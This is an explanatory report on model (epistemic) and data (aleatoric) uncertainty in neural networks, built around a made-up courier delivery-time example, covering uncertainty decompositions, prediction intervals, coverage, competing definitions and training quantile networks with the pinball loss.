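# Model uncertainty, data uncertainty and prediction intervals from quantile regression in neural networks

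## What the two kinds of uncertainty are and what a prediction interval promises

In machine learning, uncertainty quantification means giving a measure of how wrong a prediction may be along with the prediction itself. Much of the work on it concerns neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are close to the known answers for a set of examples. An ordinary network gives a single answer for each input, called a point prediction when the answer is a number. A network can also output the mean and variance of the outcomes, a probability for each possible class, or the two ends of a range.

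A point prediction doesn't show how widely real outcomes scatter around it, or whether the training examples were relevant to the input. *Uncertainty* (Weytjens, 2025), a textbook chapter for business students, describes a network trained on thousands of pictures of cats and dogs. Given a picture of a camel, the network will output "cat" or "dog" because those are its only possible outputs.

### A delivery example

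In this made-up example, a courier firm trains a network to predict how many minutes a delivery will take from the distance in kilometres. Its training trips run from 1 to 20 km. Delivery times are skewed to the long side, because a traffic jam or a locked gate can add half an hour to a trip but nothing shortens one by that much. Delays also grow with distance, because a longer road has more places to get stuck. The firm wants predictions for two addresses, one 10 km away, which is about the length of many of its past trips, and one 30 km away, which is further than any trip in the data.

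Ten recorded times for trips of about 10 km are 22, 24, 26, 27, 29, 31, 33, 36, 41 and 55 minutes, with a mean of 32.4. Networks that predict numbers are commonly trained to minimise the average squared error. The mean is the single prediction that does this, so such a network, if well trained, outputs something close to 32.4 for the nearer address. That figure is sensible for planning a driver's month but poor for telling a customer when to be at home, since six of the ten trips were faster and one took 55 minutes. For the farther address, the same network might output 92 minutes, with no indication that this is a guess, although no training trip went beyond 20 km.

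### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

Data uncertainty, also called aleatoric uncertainty, is the spread of outcomes that remains for a given input even for someone who knows the true process. The courier's ten times are an example. Recording another thousand 10 km trips would show the shape of the spread more accurately, but the next trip could still take 25 minutes or 50. The lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) compare this with measuring a table repeatedly with a ruler. The readings differ slightly, and taking more of them doesn't make any single reading less noisy.

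Model uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty, is uncertainty about the right prediction that comes from limited data or an imperfect model. For example, the courier has no data on 30 km trips. Trip time may keep rising in a straight line with distance, or drivers may join a motorway after 20 km and go faster. The training data fit both possibilities equally well. A few dozen 30 km trips would show which is right.

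Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by asking whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Somebody who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary can resolve only the second question. The paper also separates two sources of model uncertainty. The type of model may be wrong, as when a straight line is fitted to a curve, or the type may be right but there may be too little data to find the best version of it. More data of the same kind helps only with the second problem, because a straight line can't follow a curve however much data it is fitted to.

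What counts as data uncertainty depends on the inputs. Suppose the 41-minute and 55-minute trips both set out at five in the afternoon. Their lateness is noise if the network's only input is distance. Adding the departure time as a second input makes much of that noise predictable. Weytjens makes the same point about a die, whose roll could in theory be predicted from the force and angle of the throw. "Irreducible" therefore means irreducible with the given inputs, which is one reason researchers still dispute the definitions, as Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) set out in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*.

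Data uncertainty can also vary from input to input. The courier's delays vary more on longer trips, so the noise is heteroscedastic, and a single overall error figure would overstate the spread for a 2 km trip and understate it for a 20 km trip. If the spread were the same for every trip, the noise would be homoscedastic.

Some measurements support the idea that model uncertainty shrinks with more data and data uncertainty does not. In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, Kendall and Gal (2017) trained networks to judge depth from single photographs, using a quarter, a half and then all of a dataset called Make3D. They measured model uncertainty as the variance of the predictions when they switched off random parts of the network. It fell from 7.73 to 4.38 to 2.78, while their estimate of data uncertainty hardly moved, at 0.506, 0.521 and 0.485.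 When they gave the network trained on all of Make3D indoor photographs from another collection, its model uncertainty rose to 4.87. A second experiment, in which networks labelled the pixels of street scenes, fits less well. There the estimate of data uncertainty more than doubled on indoor pictures, from 0.111 to 0.264, although Kendall and Gal conclude that data uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar inputs. The estimate is itself an output of the trained network, so it is as unreliable as the network's other outputs on inputs far from the training data.

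### History of the terms

"Aleatoric" comes from the Latin *alea*, a die or chance, and "epistemic" from the Greek *epistēmē*, knowledge. The distinction is old in the study of probability, and risk engineers used it well before deep learning researchers did; Weytjens traces it to a 1996 paper by Hora. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) gave structural engineers a practical version, in which an uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller thinks more data or a refined model could reduce it, and aleatory otherwise. Kendall and Gal cited that paper when they brought both terms to deep learning for computer vision. A few machine-learning papers had used the terms earlier, but according to Bickford Smith and colleagues they became popular through work by Gal and co-authors in 2016 and 2017.

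### Splitting the total into two parts

Researchers usually measure the two kinds of uncertainty with several models that are all plausible given the training data. Each model predicts how noisy the outcomes are. The spread within each model's predictions represents data uncertainty, and the disagreement between models represents model uncertainty. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) derives a formula based on variance, which suits predictions of numbers, and one based on entropy, the usual choice for classes.

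For a number, let x be the input (the distance) and y the outcome (the minutes). Let there be M plausible models, and let the letter m pick out one of them. Model m predicts a mean μₘ(x) and a noise variance σₘ²(x), which is the average squared distance of outcomes from that mean. Write μ̄(x) for the average of the M predicted means. Then

Var(y | x) = (1/M) Σₘ σₘ²(x) + (1/M) Σₘ (μₘ(x) − μ̄(x))²

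where Σₘ means "add up over all M models". The left side is the total variance of the outcome at input x. The first term on the right, the average predicted noise variance, represents data uncertainty. The second, the variance of the predicted means, represents model uncertainty.

The sum is exact. If we pick one of the models at random and draw an outcome from it, the difference between the outcome and the overall mean equals the difference between the outcome and that model's mean plus the difference between that model's mean and the overall mean. Squaring and averaging gives the two terms above and a cross term. The cross term is zero because, within each model, the outcomes' differences from the model's mean average to zero.

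Suppose the courier has five plausible networks. For 10 km they predict means of 31, 32, 32, 33 and 34 minutes, and their noise variances average 86, which is also the variance of the ten recorded times. For 30 km they predict means of 72, 82, 92, 102 and 112 minutes, and their noise variances average 400.

| Distance | Average noise variance | Variance of the means | Total variance | Standard deviation |
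|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 86 | 1.04 | 87.04 | 9.3 minutes |
| 30 km | 400 | 200 | 600 | 24.5 minutes |

At 10 km nearly all of the uncertainty is noise, so training on more trips would barely reduce it. At 30 km a third of the variance comes from differences between the networks' predictions.

The variances of the two parts add up to the total variance, so adding their standard deviations instead overstates the uncertainty. At 30 km the standard deviations are 20 and 14.1 minutes, which sum to 34.1, but the standard deviation of the total is only 24.5. The second term measures only how much the five networks disagree. If they all extended the same straight line past 20 km, this term would be small, even though all five would be wrong if drivers take the motorway.

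For classes the formula uses entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. If p(c) is the probability of class c, the entropy is H = −Σ p(c) log p(c), with the sum running over the classes. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. An even choice between two classes has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. Let pₘ(y | x) be model m's probabilities for the classes and p̄(y | x) their average over the models. Then

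H[p̄(y | x)] = (1/M) Σₘ H[pₘ(y | x)] + I(y; m | x)

The left side is the total entropy, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual models and represents data uncertainty. The last term, I(y; m | x), is the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of model, which is how much learning the true outcome would, on average, reduce the uncertainty about which model is right. If all the models give the same probabilities, learning the outcome cannot help identify the right one, so the mutual information is zero.

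The courier could make this a classification problem by asking whether a trip will take longer than some limit. Five of the ten recorded 10 km trips took longer than 30 minutes. If all five networks output a probability of 0.5 for that limit, the total entropy and the average entropy are both 1 bit, so the mutual information is zero. For 30 km and a limit of 92 minutes, suppose the networks output 0.16, 0.31, 0.50, 0.69 and 0.84. The averaged prediction is still 0.5 and the total entropy is still 1 bit, but the average entropy of the individual networks is only 0.81 bits. The remaining 0.19 bits are mutual information. At 30 km, model uncertainty is a third of the total by variance but about a fifth by entropy, so shares computed with one measure should not be compared with shares computed with the other.

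In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) stress that splitting entropy into model and data uncertainty is a modelling convention. The same variability can count as either kind, depending on the model and its inputs.

### Quantiles and prediction intervals

Variance describes the courier's times poorly because it is a single number that treats deviations above and below the mean alike. The 55-minute trip alone accounts for almost 60% of the variance of the ten times, but the variance doesn't show whether that trip was very late or very early, whereas quantiles show the direction of the spread.

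The quantile of level τ (tau) is the value below which a share τ of outcomes falls, with τ between 0 and 1. *Single-Model Uncertainties for Deep Learning* (Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz, 2018) formally defines it as the smallest value y for which F(y) is at least τ, where F(y) is the probability of an outcome of y or less. The quantile of level 0.5 is the median. In a small sample, the exact value is partly a matter of convention. Any number between 29 and 31 minutes splits the ten trips in half, and any number between 41 and 55 has nine of them below it. Taking the middle of each gap gives a median of 30 minutes, a quantile of 48 minutes at level 0.9 and one of 23 minutes at level 0.1. With thousands of trips, the gaps nearly disappear.

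A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability. The range between the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles is an 80% interval because it leaves out a tenth of the outcomes on each side. For the courier, it runs from 23 to 48 minutes and contains eight of the ten trips. This interval is 25 minutes wide and extends 7 minutes below the median and 18 above, because the delays are skewed. An 80% interval calculated from the mean and variance, assuming a symmetric bell curve, would run from about 20.5 to 44.3 minutes, so it would start below the fastest trip and end well short of the slowest. A 90% interval needs the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles, which ten trips are too few to estimate. A quantile network, which learns to output quantiles for each input by minimising a lopsided error measure called the pinball loss, makes up for the small sample by learning from trips of many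 similar lengths.

Valdenegro-Toro and Weytjens both call a prediction interval a confidence interval. Statisticians often reserve that name for a range around a fixed unknown quantity, such as the mean time for a 10 km trip. The courier's estimate of that mean has a standard error (its typical error) of about 3 minutes with ten trips and about 0.3 minutes with a thousand. A range around the mean shrinks toward zero width as data accumulate, because it reflects only the uncertainty from limited data. The prediction interval for the next trip stays about as wide as the spread of the delays.

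An interval between two quantiles of the recorded times describes only data uncertainty. A quantile network outputs an interval for a 30 km trip just as it does for a 10 km trip, and the interval's width need not reflect the lack of recorded trips near 30 km.

### Coverage and conditional coverage

90% prediction intervals should contain the outcomes of at least 90% of new trips. The share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals, averaged over all inputs, is called coverage. It describes many predictions together, since a single trip either falls inside its interval or does not. Hüllermeier and Waegeman write the requirement as P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − δ, where X is a random new input, Y its outcome, C(X) the interval for that input and δ the tolerated share of misses, here 0.1.

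Intervals can reach high coverage by being too wide to be useful. A range from 0 to 1,000 minutes, for example, will contain practically every delivery time. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz therefore report average width along with coverage and look for the narrowest intervals that still cover enough outcomes. In their comparison of 95% intervals on the kin8nm dataset, a network trained to trade coverage directly against width covered 96% of outcomes with an average width of 0.84. Their own quantile network covered 93% with an average width of 0.23. The first network's coverage was slightly higher, but its intervals were more than three times as wide.

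Prediction intervals can also reach the promised coverage overall but fall short for some groups. Suppose the courier gives every trip an interval of the same width and checks 1,000 new trips. Of the 800 trips shorter than 15 km, 760 (95%) fall inside their intervals. The other 200 trips run from 15 to 20 km, to the far end of the delivery area. Delays are larger there and the fixed width is too narrow, so only 140 of these trips (70%) fall inside. Overall coverage is still 900 of 1,000, exactly the promised 90%.

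Intervals that meet their coverage target overall can still fall well short of it in one group. Let the group make up a share π of all trips, and let the intervals miss a share α of trips overall. In the worst case, every miss falls in that group, so its miss rate is α/π and its coverage is α(1−π)/π below the target. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives this bound for groups of patients. For the courier's 200 long trips, with α = 0.1 and π = 0.2, coverage could be as low as 50%, which is 40 points below the 90% target. A group that makes up a tenth of the trips could have no coverage at all. Coverage as low as 70% is possible only in groups that hold a third of the trips or less, so small groups need the closest checking.

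The effect also appears in real data. Zhong and colleagues forecast biomarkers of Alzheimer's disease with bands that aimed for 90% coverage. The bands met the target overall but covered only 83% of visits by the patients with the most severe symptoms. That group had 40 test visits, so the gap is about three visits and, on its own, could be due to chance. The broader pattern is harder to attribute to chance. Groups at high clinical risk fell short of their targets by 6.1 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 8.9), whereas groups defined by sex, age, education or race showed no average shortfall. Simulations in *pintervals* (2026), which describes a software package for computing intervals, gave similar results. Every method came close to its target overall, but within regions of the United States, standard methods strayed further from it than methods that took the regions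 into account.

Conditional coverage is the coverage at one particular input or within one group of inputs. The strictest form requires P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − δ for almost every input x, where the bar means "given that". The customer at 10 km cares about this kind of coverage, which is far harder to guarantee than average coverage. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) proves that no method can guarantee even an approximate version without making assumptions about the data, unless its intervals are too wide to be useful. Guarantees are still possible for a limited number of groups fixed in advance. The courier could obtain one for trips of 15 to 20 km if it has enough of them to measure the errors there, but not for trips of 30 km, where it has no errors to measure.

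## Deciding what the split between the two is for

A courier firm with an uncertain prediction can record more trips, measure something else about each trip, accept the uncertainty and quote a wide interval, or pass the address to a human dispatcher. Splitting the total uncertainty into model and data uncertainty is useful because the split sometimes shows which of these would help, while the total doesn't. If the firm had to answer at once, with no chance to learn more or decline, the source of the uncertainty might not matter. Hüllermeier and Waegeman attribute this argument to Bayesians, who express every kind of uncertainty as a probability, and reply that people can often refuse or delay a decision.

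### Which uncertainty bears on which decision

The reason to collect more examples is to reduce model uncertainty. Even if the courier recorded enough 10 km trips to remove it completely, the standard deviation at that distance would fall only from 9.33 to 9.27 minutes. At 30 km, removing it would cut the standard deviation from 24.5 to 20 minutes.

There is some evidence that the split helps with this decision in practice. In active learning, a program chooses which examples people should label next. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* compares choosing by total entropy with choosing by mutual information, the model-uncertainty part of the entropy formula. Choosing by mutual information gave more accurate models, even though mutual information was the worse estimate of how far the entropy would fall in the long run. The paper's explanation is that mutual information tracks what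 the model will learn from the next example, and active learning proceeds a few examples at a time.

Data uncertainty is the reason to measure more features, the facts about each case that the network uses as inputs. Suppose, as before, that the 41-minute and 55-minute trips set out at five in the afternoon, and that the other eight set out at quieter hours. The eight average 28.5 minutes and the two average 48. The variance of the ten times around those separate averages is 25.2 instead of 86, so departure time accounts for about 70% of what looked like noise. The courier could not have learned this from the noise variance of 86, which limits how much a new feature could gain but doesn't show which feature to measure or whether a useful one exists.

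If no data that the firm could reasonably collect would predict the remaining noise, it makes sense to accept the wide interval. A customer 10 km away can plan around "23 to 48 minutes", and the firm can check that range against past trips. Accepting an interval that is wide because of model uncertainty is worse, since its width is partly a guess.

Either kind of uncertainty can be a reason to hand the case to a person. Model uncertainty is a good reason if the person has information the network lacks. A dispatcher who has driven to the farther address knows whether the route uses the motorway, but can't predict a locked gate any better than the network can. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) mentions medical systems that use model uncertainty to flag unreliable cases for review. Data uncertainty can justify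 a handover when a mistake would have serious consequences. For example, three of the ten 10 km trips took longer than 35 minutes, so a dispatcher might send a motorcycle if a parcel must arrive within that time.

Total uncertainty may be enough for deciding when to decline a prediction. Kendall and Gal discarded the pixels with the highest uncertainty and found that accuracy on the rest rose by nearly the same amount whether they ranked pixels by data uncertainty or by model uncertainty. Each network modelled only one kind, so its estimate may have absorbed part of the other. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, describe a method that checks first for distance from the training data and then for uncertainty between classes, and declines to predict if either check fails. They point out that this system works whether or not anyone labels the checks aleatoric and epistemic.

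The decision also determines how to measure uncertainty. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* starts from a loss, which is a number for how bad each error is, and defines uncertainty as the average loss expected after taking the best available action. If the courier's loss is the squared error, this gives the variance. If it is the absolute error, the best prediction at 10 km is the median, 30 minutes, and the uncertainty is the average absolute error, 6.8 minutes. A logarithmic penalty on a predicted probability gives the entropy. Model uncertainty at 30 km is a third of the total by variance and a fifth by entropy, and which figure to use depends on what errors cost the firm.

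### Competing definitions of model uncertainty

Many researchers define model uncertainty as the part that, in Kendall and Gal's words, "can be explained away given enough data". This definition suits the decision about whether to collect more examples, but it leaves out which data and which model. For example, it excludes the error from fitting a straight line to a curve, which a more flexible model would remove but more data wouldn't.

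*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* repairs the definition by requiring a choice of loss, learning method and policy for gathering data. The reducible part is then the present uncertainty minus the uncertainty expected after gathering unlimited new data under that policy. Since nobody has unlimited data, the paper recommends estimating the reduction from a finite batch instead, which for the courier might be the next fifty trips.

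Model uncertainty can also be defined as the spread of the models that remain plausible after training. The variance and entropy formulas both measure this spread, and a firm can compute it without knowing the truth. It misses any error that the plausible models share. Wizgall and colleagues give the example of a model that is too simple for its data and makes wrong predictions that hardly vary.

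Researchers also disagree about what counts as a large spread. Kirchhof and colleagues imagine a learner that has narrowed its options to two models, one certain that the answer is yes and the other certain that it is no. Measured by mutual information, its model uncertainty is one bit, the maximum, because the two models disagree completely. Under axioms that Wimmer and colleagues proposed in 2023, it is close to zero because only two models are left. Other researchers measure model uncertainty by distance from the training data, so for them it depends on how many training examples lie near the input. The courier would be in much the same position as this learner if it were left with two models, one in which drivers take the motorway and one in which they don't. Disagreement seems the better measure there, because two very different arrival times are no use to a customer, even if they are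 the only two possibilities.

A third definition is excess error, the expected loss of the predictor in use minus that of the best possible predictor. It does detect a model that is confidently wrong, but it can also be low by luck. If the true average for 30 km trips happened to be 92 minutes, as the courier's network predicts, the excess error there would be zero, even though nothing in the trips up to 20 km could have shown the firm that the prediction was right.

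Wizgall and colleagues combine the last two definitions by averaging the excess error over every version of the truth that the data leave plausible. With squared error the result has two terms:

model uncertainty = variance of the plausible true means + (their average − the prediction in use)²

Suppose the five networks' means at 30 km, from 72 to 112 minutes, were the only plausible true means. A firm that predicts their average, 92 minutes, has a model uncertainty of 200. A firm that predicts 72 minutes has 200 + 20² = 600. In practice, the courier can't compute its model uncertainty this way, because it doesn't know which true means are plausible. Wizgall and colleagues propose this measure as a standard for testing estimators on artificial data, where the plausible true means are known.

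### Young's coin-flip example

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the definition by data and the usual measure of spread can contradict each other. The proof uses two inputs, A and B, and a hidden bit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. All the training examples are at A, where each label is a fair coin flip unrelated to the hidden bit. The task is to predict the label at B, which equals the hidden bit.

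Before any data arrive, 0 and 1 are equally likely at B, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. The hidden bit determines the label, so none of this is data uncertainty, and the entropy formula assigns the whole bit to the mutual information, as model uncertainty. A million coin flips at A carry no information about the hidden bit, so the prediction at B stays at 50:50 and the model uncertainty at 1 bit. A single label observed at B reveals the hidden bit and reduces the uncertainty there to zero.

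If model uncertainty is the part that more training data removes, this bit is not model uncertainty and must be data uncertainty. But the formula gives a data uncertainty of zero. Young concludes that no classification can satisfy both the formula and the definition.

For the courier, the hidden bit is whether drivers join the motorway after 20 km. One drive to the farther address would nearly settle this, but not entirely, because travel times are noisy. Young also covers noise. If labels at B match the hidden bit only 90% of the time, the model uncertainty starts at 0.53 bits. Ten labels at B bring it below 0.01 bits, but labels at A still never reduce it.

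When a training set includes a few examples of the rare kind, as real ones often do, ordinary data help, but slowly. With the same noise, if one training example in a thousand is at B, at least a quarter of the model uncertainty remains after 780 examples. A courier that gets one 30 km order in a thousand would do better to send a driver that distance than to wait for more such orders.

New data can increase model uncertainty. Suppose a hidden bit and an outcome are unrelated, and a sensor shows only whether they are equal. Before the reading, knowing the hidden bit wouldn't help to predict the outcome, so the model uncertainty is zero. After the reading, knowing the hidden bit would give the outcome exactly, so the model uncertainty is 1 bit. The outcome is as hard to predict as before, but its 1 bit of uncertainty has moved from data uncertainty to model uncertainty. In one of Young's simulations,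 where training data could not reveal the hidden quantity, model uncertainty rose from 0.017 to 0.021 bits as the training set grew from 2 to 32 examples. The increase was tiny but appeared in all ten repetitions.

Young therefore divides uncertainty into three parts:

- Data uncertainty, which would remain even if the hidden quantity were known.
- Sample-reducible model uncertainty, which more data of the same kind removes.
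- Mechanism-reducible model uncertainty, which only data gathered in a different way removes.

The courier's 1.04 at 10 km is sample-reducible. Most of the 200 at 30 km is probably mechanism-reducible, since another thousand short trips would say nothing about the motorway. "Collect more data" and "collect different data" are separate pieces of advice, and a single figure for model uncertainty doesn't distinguish them. (Young also proves that the disagreement within a deep ensemble, a group of separately trained networks, can miss this kind of uncertainty altogether.)

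Defenders of the usual definition can reasonably reply that "reducible" always meant reducible by some data, not necessarily by more of the same. Hüllermeier and Waegeman write of reducing uncertainty through "additional information", and a dictionary resolves their Swahili example. Kendall and Gal add to their results the caveat that enough data explains model uncertainty away "but not for out-of-distribution data". On this reading the contradiction disappears, because one label at B counts as some data.

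Young accepts this but says it gives up the original definition, since whether an uncertainty is reducible now depends on which data one can collect. Young objects more strongly to practice, where some systems respond to high model uncertainty by drawing more examples from the usual source. Researchers also check estimators by showing that estimated model uncertainty falls as the dataset grows, and at least one widely used estimator has that fall built into its formula.

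The reply seems right about what most authors meant, and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* had already made the data-gathering policy part of the definition. Young's example shows that the policy can't be left out. Kendall and Gal's measurements on unfamiliar pictures fit this. When they trained their depth network on four times as many Make3D photographs, its model uncertainty on indoor photographs from another collection fell from 15.0 to 4.87. When they trained their pixel-labelling network on four times as many street scenes, its model uncertainty on indoor pictures rose slightly, from 10.9 to 11.8 on a different scale. These estimates may be wrong, but they don't suggest that more of the same data reliably lowers model uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs.

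### Dependence on the model and its inputs

The 10 km trips showed that the effect of an unmeasured feature looks like noise. Once the feature is added, however, the average for five o'clock trips rests on only two trips, and its standard error is about 7 minutes, compared with about 3 for the average of all ten. The courier now has less data uncertainty but more model uncertainty, which is usually an improvement because recording more five o'clock trips will reduce the model uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that extra features tend to lower data uncertainty and raise model uncertainty, because a model with more inputs is harder to fit.

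The choice of model matters as much. If the courier considers only straight lines, its many trips determine the line closely, and the 30 km prediction has little model uncertainty. If it also allows the line to bend at 20 km, the same trips leave a lot of model uncertainty in that prediction. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with models that classify points by drawing a rectangle around one class. The training data determine the class of two out of three new points when the rectangles must be upright, but none of them when the rectangles may tilt.

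Researchers also disagree about how to classify misfit, the error that comes from a model being too simple. Kirchhof and colleagues describe one school that counts as data uncertainty whatever the chosen type of model couldn't remove even with infinite data. Another school counts only the spread of outcomes at each input, which makes misfit part of model uncertainty. A firm that classes misfit as irreducible may never try a better model. This report defines data uncertainty as what would remain if the true process were known, so it counts misfit as model uncertainty.

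Estimates don't always match that definition. If a network predicts a mean and a noise variance, but its mean is too rigid to follow the data, it will output a larger noise variance to compensate. A large noise estimate is therefore a reason to try a more flexible model as well as a new feature. Hüllermeier and Waegeman think misfit is a small problem for neural networks, which can follow almost any curve. That flexibility increases model uncertainty wherever data are sparse.

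Language models complicate the split further because they can ask for a missing feature. Kirchhof and colleagues give the question "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?", whose answer depends on the country. More training wouldn't help, since the missing fact is where the user lives. One reply removes the uncertainty if the model can ask which country the user means, but if the conversation has to stop there, the uncertainty behaves like noise. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen made a similar argument about engineering models. Applied to a conversation, it means the uncertainty counts as reducible until the model stops asking.

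Kirchhof and colleagues report that 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, are ambiguous. They also cite a 2024 test in which the best model, GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k, recognised ambiguous questions 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That model is now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about present systems. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that the two-way split fits conversations poorly, though they still find it useful in training, for instance in choosing which examples to label. For someone deciding what to do, asking a clarifying question is the same as measuring another feature, but for one case at a time. The courier could phone the customer and ask whether the gate will be open.

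### Where out-of-distribution inputs belong

An out-of-distribution input, such as the address 30 km away, is unlike those in the training data. Researchers have classified the uncertainty about such inputs in three ways.

Some methods in effect treat uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs as data uncertainty. They train a network to output nearly equal class probabilities for unfamiliar inputs, which is also what it should output for a familiar input that is truly ambiguous. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, object that this makes the two cases indistinguishable. They propose a third type of uncertainty, distributional uncertainty, and a network that outputs a distribution over the class probabilities instead of the probabilities alone. With two classes, an ambiguous input should give a distribution concentrated around 0.5, which means the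 odds are known to be even. An unfamiliar input should give a flat distribution from 0 to 1, which means the odds are unknown. Both distributions average to 0.5, so the average alone can't separate them. The method detected unfamiliar images better than earlier ones on two standard datasets, but training it requires a supply of unfamiliar inputs.

Most writers count uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs as model uncertainty, and this reference does the same, because the right data would reduce it. Calling it data uncertainty would suggest accepting the interval, which is the worst response when the inputs are so far from the training data that the firm has nothing to check the interval against.

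The case for a third class, for unfamiliar inputs, is better. Malinin and Gales want it because such inputs call for collecting data from the new region. That is good advice, but it also follows from Young's mechanism-reducible part, so asking which data would help gives the same answer without a new category. The boundary would also be hard to draw. A region with one in a thousand training examples is technically familiar, but for a training set of a few hundred examples it is hardly different from a region with none.

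Even when unfamiliar inputs are counted under model uncertainty, an estimate of it can be low for some of them, because the networks can all make similar wrong predictions. The courier should therefore also check whether an address is within the 1 to 20 km that its trips cover.

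## Training a network to predict quantiles

For addresses within 20 km, most of the courier's uncertainty is noise, so a customer needs a range that follows the shape of that noise. A quantile network can learn such a range directly from past trips. It differs from an ordinary network only in its outputs and its loss, the number that training minimizes. Koenker and Bassett introduced quantile regression in 1978 for linear models. *Estimation of temperature and precipitation uncertainties using quantile neural networks* (Brettin and Zanna, 2026) traces its use with neural networks to White in 1992 and Taylor in 2000.

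### The pinball loss

Let y be the recorded outcome, q the prediction and τ the quantile level. The pinball loss is

ℓ(y, q) = τ (y − q) if y ≥ q

ℓ(y, q) = (1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q

With τ = 0.85, each minute a trip runs later than the prediction adds 0.85 to the loss, and each minute it runs earlier adds 0.15. Predicting too low therefore adds almost six times as much loss as predicting too high by the same amount, so the best prediction is a high one. With τ = 0.5, both errors add the same loss, and the best prediction is the median.

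The best prediction is exactly the quantile of level τ. To see why, raise q by a tiny amount. The outcomes below q, a share F(q) of the total, are now further from the prediction, and each adds to the loss at a rate of 1 − τ. The outcomes above q, a share 1 − F(q), are now closer, and each reduces the loss at a rate of τ. The expected loss therefore changes at the rate

d/dq E[ℓ(y, q)] = (1 − τ) F(q) − τ (1 − F(q)) = F(q) − τ

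The derivative of the expected loss with respect to q is negative while F(q), the share of outcomes below q, is less than τ, and positive once it is greater. The expected loss is therefore lowest where F(q) = τ. The argument doesn't assume that the outcomes follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution.

The table gives the total pinball loss over the ten recorded 10 km trips for three predictions at τ = 0.85.

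| Prediction | Cost of later trips | Cost of earlier trips | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 minutes | 0.85 × 24 = 20.4 | 0.15 × 60 = 9.0 | 29.4 |
| 41 minutes | 0.85 × 14 = 11.9 | 0.15 × 100 = 15.0 | 26.9 |
| 55 minutes | 0 | 0.15 × 226 = 33.9 | 33.9 |

The minimum is at 41 minutes, the smallest value with at least 85% of the trips at or below it. The slopes match the formula. Between 36 and 41 minutes F(q) is 0.8, so the loss per trip falls by 0.05 for each extra minute, which adds up to 2.5 over ten trips and five minutes. Between 41 and 55 minutes F(q) is 0.9, and the loss rises at the same rate. At τ = 0.9 the slope between 41 and 55 is zero and the loss is 22.6 throughout, so any number in that gap can serve as the 0.9 quantile of these trips.

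At τ = 0.95 the loss falls from 25.8 at 36 minutes to 18.3 at 41 and 11.3 at 55, then rises, so the minimum is at the slowest trip. If that trip had taken 75 minutes, the estimate would be 75. At τ = 0.05 the minimum is at the fastest trip, 22 minutes. A 90% interval from these ten trips alone would run from 22 to 55 minutes and contain all of them. A network does better because it also learns from trips of similar length, but the ends of its interval still depend on few trips.

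### Outputs, training and reading off the interval

The simplest quantile network has one output for each level. For a 90% interval and a point prediction, the courier needs the levels 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95, so its network has three outputs that share all the earlier layers. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019) recommends sharing layers because this takes less computation than training a separate network for each end of the interval. Nareklishvili, Polson and Sokolov (2025), in *Generative Quantile Bayesian Prediction*, write the training loss as the sum of the pinball losses over the levels, averaged over the examples.

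Simply adding the losses gives some levels more influence than others. For the ten trips, the smallest possible losses at levels 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95 are 5.2, 34 and 11.3. The median accounts for about two thirds of the total, so training may do too little to fit the ends of the interval. Brettin and Zanna, whose network has 19 outputs at levels 0.05 apart, correct for this by dividing each level's loss by its expected value under a normal distribution, which gives the 0.95 level almost four times the weight of the median.

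Alternatively, the network can take the quantile level τ as an extra input and have a single output. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz call this Simultaneous Quantile Regression. During training, the program draws a random τ between 0 and 1 for each example at each step, feeds it to the network along with the distance, and uses the same τ in the pinball loss. The trained network can then output the quantile at any level. *QUTCC* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this design to reconstruct medical and scientific images, with the 0.5 level as the image and two outer levels as the error bars of each pixel.

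A network that can output any quantile describes the whole distribution, because outcomes are dense where the quantiles lie close together. At 10 km, the courier's quantiles at levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 are 23, 30 and 48 minutes. So 40% of these trips take between 23 and 30 minutes, or 5.7% per minute, and another 40% take between 30 and 48 minutes, or 2.2% per minute. Ye and colleagues use the same calculation, with many closely spaced levels, to estimate the distribution of each pixel.

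Training the courier's three-output network takes these steps:

1. Divide the recorded trips into a training set, a validation set for deciding when to stop, and a calibration set for correcting the finished interval.
2. Give the network random starting weights.
3. Take a small batch of training trips, feed in their distances and compute the three outputs for each trip.
4. Compute the pinball loss of each output against the recorded time, add the losses for the three levels and average over the batch.
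5. Work out how each weight affects this loss, and move every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5. After each pass through the training set, compute the loss on the validation set, and stop when it no longer improves.

If the level is an input, step 3 also draws a random τ for each trip.

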